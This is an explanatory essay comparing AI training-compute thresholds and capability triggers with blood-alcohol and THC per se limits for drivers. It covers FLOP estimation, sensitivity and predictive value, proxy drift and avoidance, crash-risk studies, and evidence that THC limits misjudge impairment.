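# Compute thresholds and capability triggers for AI, compared with blood limits and impairment tests for drivers

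## What is a proxy rule, and how is its accuracy judged?

Drug-driving laws aim to keep impaired drivers off the road, and a newer set of laws aims to keep dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) models under control. Impairment, meaning a reduced ability to drive safely, shows in how a person steers and brakes and, over many drivers, in crash statistics. The danger of a model shows in what people manage to do with it, or in what it does without supervision. No instrument can measure impairment or danger directly, so legislators have based rules on the concentration of a drug in a driver's blood and the amount of computation a developer used to train a model, which can be measured.

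A proxy rule is triggered by a measurable quantity that stands in for the harm or danger the rule is about. Speed limits are a familiar example. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how rules for new technologies go wrong, discusses the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's point that "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it leaves out harmful ones. Most proxy rules do both to some extent.

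Legislatures accept a proxy rule's bad fit because the rule has practical advantages. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) uses a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% as one of its examples. With a fixed limit, prosecutors have simpler facts to prove, police have less discretion to abuse, and drivers know in advance where the line is. The limit also applies even if a drunk driver sincerely believes that he is fine to drive. A company that has to judge its own product just before launch probably has a similar problem with self-assessment, though money rather than alcohol would cloud its judgment.

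Drug-driving limits and AI thresholds developed separately, and nobody seems to have compared them in print. The closest is a commentary in which the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, defends AI thresholds by noting that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is also somewhat arbitrary. The comparison is worth making because driving law has decades of data on alcohol, for which a blood limit works well, and cannabis, for which it works badly, while AI thresholds date only from 2023.

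### The rules on each side

For drivers, the main proxy rule is the per se limit, a drug concentration in the body above which driving is an offence, with no need to prove impairment. For alcohol, the limit in most US states is a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood. For cannabis, the measure is the blood level of delta-9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), the main intoxicating substance, in nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL). By May 2019, 18 states had passed per se laws for THC modelled on the alcohol limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marijuana Use and Highway Safety*. A field sobriety test is a more direct alternative, in which an officer scores a driver on a standardised set of roadside tasks to judge whether they are impaired.

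The AI counterpart of the per se limit is the compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The counterpart of the roadside test is the capability trigger, which imposes duties once a test shows that a model has a specified dangerous ability, or once the developer cannot show that the model lacks it. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do or help with something seriously harmful, such as a cyberattack. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one capability trigger from the AI company Anthropic: the ability to give significant help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to people with only a basic technical education.

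*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that regulators have used compute thresholds, while capability triggers appear mostly in developers' own policies. Timing explains much of this difference. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) concedes that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release. They can estimate compute before training starts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that outsiders, such as the operators of computing facilities, may be able to check the compute estimate.

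### Training compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares the model's predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. All of this is multiplication and addition. One such operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations used in training.

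FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers advertise. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. Run for a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

For most language models there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

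*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model GPT-3, explains the 6 as a count of operations per parameter per token. When the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations, which adds four.

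The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an annex with worked cases. In one of them the European Commission takes a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

A thousand A100 chips running at half their rated speed would take five or six days to do that. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act, 10²⁵ FLOP, is about 130 times higher. The threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, was 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's.

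The formula counts every parameter for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts only the active ones. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones, takes more computation per token because the model has to generate the answers first. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate an answer, another through a reference copy of the model, and then the usual training step, for a total of ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

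People disagree more about which compute to count. The European Commission wants developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training samples and keeps the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data is public. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, the first and largest stage, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. That figure is from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, and is now badly out of date. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, an error of that size will seldom change which side a model falls on. Compute can therefore be measured with reasonable accuracy, but how well it identifies dangerous models is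 a separate question.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a regulator faces 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and a compute threshold sorts them as in this table. The numbers are invented.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Below the threshold | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the rule catches, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, here 81 out of 90, also 90%. Even with both figures at 90%, only 9 of the 18 models above the line are dangerous. That 50% is the rule's positive predictive value, the chance that a case it flags is dangerous.

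Doctors and patients regularly confuse sensitivity with predictive value. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that is positive for about 86% of men who have the disease. The chance that a man with a positive result has cancer also depends on how many healthy men test positive, so the 86% figure alone does not show that he almost certainly has it.

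Now keep the same rule and the same 10 dangerous models, but let there be 1,000 models altogether. The rule still catches 9 of the 10. It also flags 10% of the 990 harmless ones, which is 99 models. Of 108 alarms, 9 are true, and the predictive value has dropped to about 8% although the rule is exactly as good as before. In general, if p is the share of cases that are dangerous (the base rate),

predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

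When p is small, the second term in the bracket is much larger than the first, even for a very good test. *One or two serological assay testing strategy for diagnosis of HBV and HCV infection?*, a study of blood tests for hepatitis, gives the example of a test with 99% specificity. False positives equalled true positives when 1% of people had the infection, and outnumbered them more than ten to one when fewer than 0.1% did.

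The share of alarms that are false therefore depends heavily on whom the authorities measure. Police who take blood only from drivers seen weaving across the road start from a high base rate. At a random checkpoint the base rate is low, so with the same limit and the same laboratory, a larger share of the accused drivers will be wrongly accused. Whether a predictive value of 8% is tolerable depends on what follows from an alarm. It might be acceptable if the developer only has to notify a regulator, but it would be unacceptable as the basis for a criminal conviction. A higher cutoff produces fewer false alarms but more misses, so moving it doesn't remove the problem.

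*Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, though it says they can shift somewhat with the population. The shift can be large for a legal proxy.

### How a proxy misses

The simplest failure is that the proxy never tracked its target closely. For AI, Heim and Koessler describe three links between training compute and risk: more compute goes with lower pretraining loss (the model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link is imperfect, and the imperfections add up. If every link had a correlation of 0.8, and the errors at each link were unrelated, compute and risk would correlate at only about 0.5. Drug-driving law has the same problem with drugs other than alcohol. The US traffic safety agency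 NHTSA left per se limits out of the model drug-driving law it published in 2009 because researchers had not established how blood levels of those drugs relate to impaired driving.

A proxy can also start out accurate and become less so. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines exceeding 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached that speed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that six revisions had raised the limit to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit on single machines no longer made much sense.

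A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. Computation gets cheaper, so more harmless models exceed the threshold. Algorithms also become more efficient, so developers need less training compute to reach a given capability, and dangerous models can fall below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this second trend the most widely discussed structural threat to regulation by compute. Blood alcohol limits have no real equivalent to these trends, because a given concentration affects a driver roughly as it did fifty years ago.

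People also respond to the rule itself. After the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fall within the limits and sold the new versions there until the Commerce Department changed the rule a year later. The modified chips were legal but still useful for training advanced models, which the rule was supposed to prevent.

Avoidance defeats a rule only when there is an easy way to lower the proxy without lowering the danger. A driver who wants to stay under the alcohol limit has to drink less or wait longer, and either one makes him safer. Heim and Koessler argue that compute resembles alcohol in this respect, because with a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model. Their argument depends heavily on the architecture and algorithm staying fixed. Developers can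 also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or let a model compute for longer when it answers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists both as ways to gain capability that a training threshold does not capture.

Distinguishing these failures is useful because they need different fixes. Regularly updating the number can correct for drift, but it can't fix a badly chosen proxy.

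### What to check the proxy against

The table of 100 models depends on knowing which ten are dangerous, and in practice this is the hardest thing to find out. Researchers check a test's accuracy against an independent measure called the validation criterion. A sensitivity or specificity figure means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

For drivers, the criterion should be crash risk or driving performance, measured on the road or in a simulator. Suppose researchers instead check a field sobriety test by asking whether the drivers who failed it had blood concentrations above the legal limit. If the two agree 90% of the time, the roadside test predicts blood concentration. This is evidence about impairment only if blood concentration predicts impairment, which is disputed for cannabis.

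A test and its criterion are even easier to confuse with AI, because the same evaluation can serve as either. Researchers checking whether compute thresholds pick out the right models may use as their criterion a dangerous-capability evaluation or a capability index, which is a single score that combines many benchmarks. When a law uses an evaluation as a capability trigger, the evaluation becomes the test being judged and needs its own criterion. For example, high scores on virology questions would have to predict that the model gives real help to someone in a laboratory.

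Researchers can check a blood limit against many actual deaths, because drivers impaired by alcohol are associated with more than 10,000 road deaths a year in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. The large-scale harms that compute thresholds are meant to prevent have so far been too rare for anyone to calculate a sensitivity from them. Researchers therefore have to check compute thresholds against measured capabilities, which are themselves a stand-in for the harm.

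## Why does a blood limit work for alcohol?

A blood limit works for alcohol because the concentration in a driver's blood is an unusually good measure of the danger. Alcohol moves from the blood to the brain within minutes, the body clears it at a nearly constant rate, and crash risk climbs steeply as the concentration rises. Studies done decades apart in several American cities found similar relationships between concentration and crash risk.

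### From the drink to the brain

Alcohol mixes freely with water and doesn't dissolve in fat, so after a drink it spreads through the water in the body. Perry, Doroudgar and Van Dyke (2017), in *Ethanol Forensic Toxicology*, put body water at about 61% of weight for men and 50% for women. They estimate that one standard US drink (14 grams of alcohol) produces a BAC of about 0.02 in a 200-pound man and 0.04 in a 125-pound woman. Food also affects BAC, because it slows the emptying of the stomach into the small intestine, where the body absorbs most of the alcohol. A law that counted drinks would therefore treat drivers with very different BACs alike. BAC already reflects the driver's size and whether they have eaten. Training compute is more like the number of drinks, because it measures what went into a model rather than the state the model ended up in.

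Alcohol impairs driving by acting on the brain, which police can't sample. Thierauf-Emberger, Schuldis and colleagues (2023), in *Ethanol Kinetics in the Human Brain Determined by Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy*, gave ten volunteers a calculated dose of alcohol, tracked its level in their brains with a scanner, and took blood samples between scans. Brain and blood levels correlated at 0.93 across the group. The correlation was at least 0.97 within each of nine volunteers, and the tenth had one odd blood reading that the researchers could not explain. The experiment is good evidence that the two levels rise and fall together, but the scanner seems to detect only about 63% of the alcohol in brain tissue, so the evidence about their exact ratio is weaker.

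Police usually test breath instead of blood, which adds some error. They convert the result to a blood level with a fixed ratio, commonly assuming that blood contains 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath. *Reflections on variability in the blood–breath ratio of ethanol* (Jones and Cowan, 2020) explains that countries also use such a ratio to derive breath limits from blood limits, although the true ratio varies.

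### Working back to the time of driving

Police rarely get a sample at the moment of a crash, so it helps a great deal that alcohol leaves the blood at a steady pace. The liver does most of the work with an enzyme that reaches full capacity at a BAC of only about 0.017 to 0.022, according to *Principles of dose-setting in toxicology studies*. Above that level the liver removes roughly the same amount every hour, however much the person has drunk. Perry and colleagues give an average fall in BAC of 0.0155 per hour, with 95% of people between 0.010 and 0.022. This makes a simple calculation possible:

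BAC while driving ≈ measured BAC + (hourly fall × hours since driving)

Take their example of a driver whose breath test, two hours after an accident, shows 0.07. The best estimate for the time of the accident is

0.07 + (0.0155 × 2) = 0.101

Depending on how fast the driver's liver clears alcohol, the estimated blood alcohol level on the road is about 0.089 to 0.113. The driver was almost certainly over the 0.08 limit while driving, despite being under it at the police station.

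The calculation assumes that the driver had already absorbed the alcohol, but beer on an empty stomach takes about 40 minutes to produce its peak BAC. If someone empties a glass and crashes fifteen minutes later, their BAC may still have been rising, and adding back two hours of elimination would then overstate the level at the time of the crash. The calculation also assumes that elimination is steady, but it slows near zero. Mihan, Toennes and colleagues (2026), in *On the Possibility of retrograde calculation of blood alcohol concentrations below 0.15‰*, pooled controlled drinking experiments with 87 volunteers and found an average fall equivalent to about 0.016 per hour, close to the older figure. Below a BAC of roughly 0.015, the fall slowed to about half that, which fits with an enzyme no longer working at capacity. German experts normally assume a fall of only about 0.010 per hour,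 in the suspect's favour, but even that can be too fast at these low levels.

*Theoretical and retrograde calculation of blood alcohol* (Wu and Benowitz, 2025) describes a fatal crash that shows how much better a late measurement is than a drinking history for estimating earlier BAC. A supervisor sent a factory worker home at 4:45 pm, and at 8:30 pm her BAC was 0.22. Her victim's family sued the employer, so an expert had to estimate her BAC when she left work. Working back from the test gave a range of 0.26 to 0.31, while working forward from her precise account of what she had drunk gave 0.14 to 0.46.

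### What the crash studies found

A BAC reading therefore describes the alcohol in a driver's brain fairly well. The classic study of whether it also predicts crashes took place in Grand Rapids, Michigan. Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University, who had earlier invented the Breathalyzer, led a team that studied a year of the city's accidents from July 1962. They used a case-control design, comparing drivers who had an accident (the cases) with similar drivers who did not (the controls). To find controls, the team drew 2,000 records at random from 27,000 earlier accidents, went to each location at the same hour and on the same day of the week, and stopped four passing drivers. More than 95% of the drivers they approached cooperated, but the team missed 2,764 of the 9,353 accident drivers.

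*Alcohol and Road Accidents* (Allsop, 1966) reprints the counts used to calculate relative risk. Among drivers with a BAC below 0.01, there were 4,992 accident drivers and 6,756 controls, or 0.74 accident drivers per control. Between 0.15 and 0.16, there were 33 accident drivers and 4 controls, or 8.25 per control. Dividing 8.25 by 0.74 gives a crash risk about 11 times that of sober drivers, though this figure is shaky because it depends on only four controls. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times the risk for drivers just above 0.05, 1.9 times just above 0.08 and 5 times just above 0.10.

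The numbers usually quoted from the study are higher. *February 4 1964 drinking and driving* (2014), a post on the history blog The 60s at 50, gives them as double the risk at 0.06, six to seven times at 0.10, and more than 25 times at 0.15. These are risks of causing an accident, whereas the counts above refer to being in one. Borkenstein's team did not investigate who was at fault. They assumed that every driver in a single-vehicle accident had caused it, that exactly half of the drivers in multi-vehicle accidents were innocent, and that the innocent half had drunk as much as the controls. Allsop called the procedure "somewhat arbitrary" and advised considerable caution with the results.

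Strangely, the data also showed slightly fewer accidents among drivers with blood alcohol levels between 0.01 and 0.04 than among sober drivers. Allsop traced this to drinking habits. Frequent drinkers had fewer accidents in general, and they made up a larger share of the drivers with a little alcohol in their blood than of the sober ones. When he compared drivers with similar drinking habits, risk seemed to rise steadily from the lowest alcohol levels, although the evidence at those levels was statistically weak.

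Two later studies matched their controls more closely by returning to the scene exactly one week after each crash and stopping two drivers. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* (2005), by Blomberg and colleagues, covered 2,871 crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Its estimates were also corrected for drivers who fled the scene or refused a test, a group likely to include many drunk drivers. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites the study as putting crash risk at 1.38 times that of a sober driver at 0.05, 2.69 times at 0.08 and nearly 5 times at 0.10.

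The most recent of the three comes from Virginia Beach, where researchers attended crashes around the clock for 20 months and breath-tested 3,353 crash drivers and 6,868 controls. Compton and Berning (2015), in *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk*, report these risks after adjusting for age and sex:

| BAC | Crash risk compared with a sober driver |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.07 times |
| 0.08 | 3.93 times |
| 0.10 | 5.64 times |
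| 0.15 | 12.18 times |

These estimates are probably too low for the worst drivers, because the researchers had to leave out anyone too impaired to give informed consent. Two-thirds of the crashes involved only property damage, and alcohol appears to raise the risk of fatal crashes more. The three studies disagree by about a factor of two at 0.08, but at 0.10 they all find a risk roughly five times that of a sober driver. They were done in different cities over half a century, and few proxy rules have evidence this consistent.

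### From drunkenness to a number

Early drink-driving laws banned driving while drunk or intoxicated, and prosecutors had to prove this with an officer's account of the driver's speech, walk and breath. This evidence was poor, partly because the smell of drink can linger for hours after the alcohol has gone, as Perry and colleagues point out. Chemical tests first entered the law as support for such testimony. In 1939 Indiana let courts presume that a driver at 0.15 or above was intoxicated, but the driver could still argue that he was not. A per se limit removed that argument. Norway had adopted one in 1936, Britain followed in 1967 with a limit of 0.08, and US states gradually changed their presumptions into per se limits.

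Most US states had settled on a limit of 0.10 before Congress threatened in 2000 to withhold highway money from any state that did not adopt 0.08. All of them had adopted it by 2004. The case for the change rested on the crash studies and on laboratory research. In a review summarised by the NTSB, Moskowitz and Fiorentino looked for the lowest BAC at which at least half of the tests of a given skill showed consistent impairment. It was about 0.03 for vigilance, 0.04 for vision, 0.05 for tracking a moving target and 0.06 for choosing between responses. For simple reaction time it was 0.10, which may be why many drinkers feel fine at 0.08.

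The same evidence supports a limit of 0.05, which much of the world has adopted. By 2018, England, Wales and Malta were the only places in Europe that still had a limit of 0.08, according to the University of Glasgow's *Reduction in the legal blood alcohol limit has had no impact*. AAAM (2016), an association of road-injury specialists, lists Norway, Russia and Sweden at 0.02. In the United States, Utah has moved to 0.05 and the other 49 states have kept 0.08, according to the National Safety Council's *Impairment Begins with the First Drink*.

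### Did lower limits save lives?

Lowering the American limit from 0.10 to 0.08 seems to have reduced the harm from drunk driving. The NTSB cites 14 independent US studies in which alcohol-related crashes, injuries or deaths fell by between 5% and 16%. This is a modest part of a larger decline. EHS Today's *National Transportation Safety Board Seeks Lower Alcohol Limits* reports that annual deaths in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver dropped from 21,113 in 1982 to 9,878 in 2011. Changing attitudes and other new laws also contributed to that drop.

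Scotland cut its limit from 0.08 to 0.05 in December 2014, while England and Wales kept theirs. *An evaluation of the effects of lowering blood alcohol concentration limits* (Haghpanahan, Lewsey and colleagues, 2018) used England and Wales as a comparison group. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Driving the limit down* (2018), the study found no significant change in Scottish accident rates, and a 7% rise relative to England and Wales. A stricter limit seems unlikely to cause accidents, so something else probably differed between the two areas.

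NIHR Evidence's *A lower drink drive limit in Scotland is not linked to reduced* reports that the researchers mainly blamed weak enforcement, including too little random breath testing. Police Professional's *Stricter drink-drive limit has ‘no effect’ in reducing accidents* reports that a separate team at the University of Bath also found no fall in alcohol-related accidents. That team noted that police did no more breath tests after the limit was lowered than before.

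Another possible reason is that few drivers who crash have a BAC between 0.05 and 0.08. In Virginia Beach, only 18 of the 3,353 crash drivers did, while 95 were above 0.08. If the pattern in Scotland was similar, a lower limit could not prevent many accidents unless it also persuaded heavier drinkers to drink less or stay off the road. Utah's results look better. In 2022 the NTSB said an NHTSA study had confirmed that the state's lower limit saved lives, though the NTSB had by then been campaigning for a 0.05 limit for almost a decade. The evidence that crash risk rises with BAC is much stronger than the evidence that any particular cut in the limit will reduce deaths.

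### Who the limit misjudges

The same BAC impairs some people more than others. Wu and Benowitz accept that a tolerant drinker may not be physiologically impaired at 0.14, well above any legal limit. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, an expert witness argued that tolerance, driving ability, age and sex matter much less than BAC and the difficulty of the driving task. That may be true of impairment in a laboratory, but the increase in crash risk at a given BAC differs greatly between groups of drivers. Zador, Krawchuk and Voas (2000) estimated that a BAC of about 0.09 multiplied the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 11 for drivers aged 35 and over, and by 52 for men aged 16 to 20.

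The limit also leaves out drivers who are dangerous below it. In Virginia Beach, a driver at 0.05 had twice the crash risk of a sober driver but was under the legal limit. *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk* reports that, among people who had not used marijuana, drivers with BACs between 0.01 and 0.07 had 2.66 times the odds of a fatal crash compared with sober drivers.

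Nearly everyone who drives home at 0.09 arrives safely, because four or five times a very small risk is still a small risk. The limit is therefore a poor predictor of which drivers will crash. Legislators accept this because the offence is exposing other people to risk, which drivers over the limit do whether or not they crash.

Lawmakers have dealt with some of the errors of a single limit by setting more than one. US commercial drivers have had a federal limit of 0.04 since 1988, and every state sets a limit between 0.00 and 0.02 for drivers under 21. States also kept the older offence of driving while impaired, so a driver below the general limit can still be prosecuted, with roadside tests as supporting evidence. A tolerant drinker who drives at 0.09 gets no such adjustment, because courts have no reliable way to tell him apart from the many drivers who wrongly believe they are like him.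 Staying under the limit is also a small burden for him, which makes it easier to justify a conviction without proof of impairment.

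## Why do blood limits misjudge drivers who have used cannabis?

Many people drive worse for a few hours after using cannabis, but a blood test doesn't reliably identify them. Most of the THC leaves the blood before the impairment ends. In regular users, a small amount stays in the blood for days after the impairment has gone. Drivers who are still impaired can therefore pass a test based on a THC limit, while drivers who are no longer impaired can be convicted.

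### How THC moves through the body

THC dissolves in fat, so it does not spread evenly through the body's water as alcohol does. After someone inhales cannabis, the THC level in their blood peaks within minutes, then falls steeply as the brain and other fatty tissues absorb the drug, while the effects are still growing. *An Evaluation of Data from Drivers Arrested for Driving Under the Influence* (Logan, Kacinko and Beirness, 2016) cites an experiment in which occasional users' blood levels fell below 5 ng/mL within one to two hours of smoking, and frequent users' within three to four. The effects last longer than that. *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes* (Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues, 2025) puts them at three to five hours after inhaling cannabis and up to eight hours after eating it. The liver also converts some THC into 11-hydroxy-THC, which is at least as intoxicating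 and which most legal limits do not cover.

Body fat stores THC and slowly releases it back into the blood. In someone who uses cannabis most days, new THC arrives before the old has gone, so the blood may never fully clear. A reading of 3 ng/mL could come from an occasional user who smoked two hours ago and is still high, or from a daily user who last smoked two days ago. *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance* cites an experiment in which the average peak in blood serum was 120.9 ng/mL for heavy users and 49.1 ng/mL for occasional users, even though everyone followed the same smoking procedure.

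An expert can estimate a driver's earlier alcohol level from a late blood sample, but no such simple correction exists for THC. Its level falls fast at first and then very slowly, and the pattern depends on how the person took it and how often they use it. Blood is also often drawn late. Logan and colleagues cite figures from Colorado, where blood in vehicular homicide and assault cases was drawn an average of 2.3 hours after police were dispatched, and eight hours after in one case. In their own data, the gap between arrest and blood draw averaged 74 minutes. A driver stopped near a hospital will tend to have a higher reading than one stopped in the countryside, even if both smoked the same amount at the same time.

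The length of the delay explained only about 3% of the variation in THC among those arrested drivers. They had presumably smoked different amounts at different times before police stopped them, and those differences would have affected their THC levels more than an extra half hour of delay.

### Weaving in a simulator

In *The failings of per se limits to detect cannabis-induced driving impairment* (2021), Arkell, Spindle and colleagues tested the limits on 14 people whose dose and timing they knew. The participants used cannabis no more than twice a week. In each of three sessions, at least a week apart, they inhaled vapour from cannabis rich in THC, cannabis with equal parts THC and cannabidiol (CBD, another compound in the plant), or a placebo. Neither they nor the researchers knew which one it was. The participants drove a simulator 30 minutes and 3.5 hours later, and gave blood and saliva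 before each drive.

The researchers measured impairment by how much the car wove within its lane. The simulator records the car's sideways position x at n moments, and the standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP) is

SDLP = √[(1/n) × Σ(x − average x)²]

SDLP measures how much a driver drifts from side to side, so a driver who keeps a steady line has a low SDLP even if the line is close to the edge of the lane. Arkell and colleagues counted drivers as impaired if their SDLP was more than 2 cm higher than at the same point in their placebo session. Researchers expect an increase of about 2 cm at a BAC of 0.05.

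Each of the 14 people drove after both kinds of THC cannabis, so there were 28 drives at each time point. The table compares these drives with a limit of 5 ng/mL in whole blood.

| | After 30 minutes | After 3.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Drives over the limit | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Drives that met the impairment criterion | 15 (54%) | 16 (57%) |
| Errors made by the limit | 13 false alarms | 16 misses |

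After half an hour everyone was over the limit, but 46% of the drives did not meet the criterion for impairment. After 3.5 hours nobody was over the limit, but 57% of the drives met the criterion. By then the median THC level was 1.0 ng/mL in plasma (the liquid part of blood), or about 0.7 in whole blood. Whether drivers were over the limit depended on when they drove, not on whether they were impaired. Lowering the limit to 1 ng/mL would have helped little, since at 3.5 hours it would have caught 6 of the 16 impaired drives and flagged 4 of the 12 others.

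In two participants, THC levels did not match how well they drove. One man had 41 ng/mL of THC in his plasma and rated his confidence to drive at zero out of 100, but he wove only 2 cm more than on the placebo. One woman had no detectable THC at 3.5 hours and felt much more confident than she had earlier, but she wove 13 cm more than on the placebo.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because SDLP varies a good deal even in sober people. The same woman's SDLP in the placebo session was 30 cm on the first drive and 24 cm on the second, a difference three times as large as the cutoff for impairment. Chance must therefore have put some drives in the wrong category, which would make any blood limit look worse than it is. Oddly, as many drives also counted as impaired after 3.5 hours as after 30 minutes. *Cannabis Use and Car Crashes* (Preuss, Huestis and colleagues, 2021) describes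 a trial on real roads in which 26 occasional users wove more 40 to 100 minutes after inhaling THC but not significantly more after four to five hours. The figure of 57% may well be too high.

*Driving Performance and Cannabis Users’ Perception of Safety* (2022) reports a much larger trial, in which Thomas Marcotte and colleagues at the University of California San Diego gave 191 regular users a placebo cigarette or one with 5.9% or 13.4% THC. The THC groups drove worse than the placebo group and did not fully recover until 4.5 hours after smoking, but again, people in those groups with more THC in their blood drove no worse than people with less. This may be partly because participants smoked as much as they liked and seem to have stopped at a similar level of intoxication, whatever their blood level. That would hide a relationship between dose and impairment. But drivers outside the laboratory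 also choose their own dose, so police would face the same difficulty.

When researchers fix the dose, more THC does lead to worse driving. *How Do Cannabis Edibles Affect Driving?* (Kuntz, 2026) reports a Toronto trial in which 40 people ate gummies containing 0, 2, 10 or 20 mg of THC and drove a simulator two and five hours later. SDLP, a measure of how much a car weaves in its lane, was 2.0 cm higher after 10 mg than after the placebo, and 3.3 cm higher after 20 mg. Blood THC peaked at only 1.6 ng/mL after the 10 mg dose and 3.4 ng/mL after the 20 mg dose. The typical participant would therefore have stayed under a 5 ng/mL limit even after the highest dose, because THC from food enters the blood slowly and peaks at a lower level than THC from smoking.

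### Arrested drivers above and below the limit

A limit has to work on the drivers police stop. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, Logan and colleagues collected records of 602 drivers arrested for impaired driving who had THC and no other drug in their blood. Officers trained to recognise drug use had given each driver a set of coordination tests. The comparison group was 349 drug-free people, most of them volunteers, who had taken the same tests.

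Only 6% of the arrested drivers completed the walk-and-turn test without an error, compared with 55.5% of the drug-free group. On the one-leg stand, the figures were 24% and 67%. Some of this gap is inevitable, because police had arrested these drivers for seeming impaired and most people perform worse than usual during an arrest.

Within the arrested group, however, the amount of THC made almost no difference. Levels ranged from 1 to 47 ng/mL, and their correlation with errors was −0.02 on the walk-and-turn and 0.005 on the one-leg stand. On a third test, touching the nose with a fingertip, the correlation was 0.08, which was statistically significant but accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Drivers above and below 5 ng/mL, the limit in Washington and Montana, did equally well on the walk-and-turn and the one-leg stand. On the finger-to-nose test, 40% of the higher group missed on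 all six attempts, compared with 29% of the lower group.

Logan and colleagues then calculated how well various THC limits would pick out people who failed at least one part of the standard field sobriety test:

| THC limit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ng/mL | 80% | 70% |
| 2 ng/mL | 72% | 75% |
| 3 ng/mL | 60% | 78% |
| 5 ng/mL | 40% | 84% |
| 10 ng/mL | 14% | 95% |

These figures make the limits look better than they are, because the calculation included the drug-free group. Every arrested driver had at least 1 ng/mL and the drug-free group had none, so the first row only compares arrested cannabis users with sober volunteers. The specificity of 84% at 5 ng/mL also comes largely from people with no THC. Among the arrested drivers alone, the 5 ng/mL limit did no better than chance at identifying those who failed the sobriety test. The published percentages imply that about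 49% of those who failed were over the limit, as were about 53% of those who passed.

Logan and colleagues concluded that no numerical limit for THC could be scientifically supported. In their laboratory results from a separate set of arrested drivers, only 49% of the 1,117 who had used cannabis but no alcohol or other drugs reached the limit of 5 ng/mL. The share was just 30% among all 4,799 drivers with traces of cannabis, but most of them had also been drinking, and police could often have charged them for the alcohol.

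Studies of arrested drivers could hide a real relationship between THC level and impairment. Police arrest people who look impaired, whatever their THC level, so the sample leaves out many unimpaired drivers with low levels. *The relationship between clinical impairment and blood drug concentration* (Hjelmeland, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to check this, because it applied one method to several drugs. It used nine years of Norwegian national records on 15,514 apprehended drivers, each of whom had a single type of drug in the blood and had undergone a clinical test of impairment.

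| Drug | Impaired at lowest concentrations | Impaired at highest concentrations | Correlation with degree of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 60% | 97% | 0.55 |
| Benzodiazepines (sedatives) | 38% | 76% | 0.38 |
| THC | 41% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Amphetamines | 43% | 58% | 0.08 |

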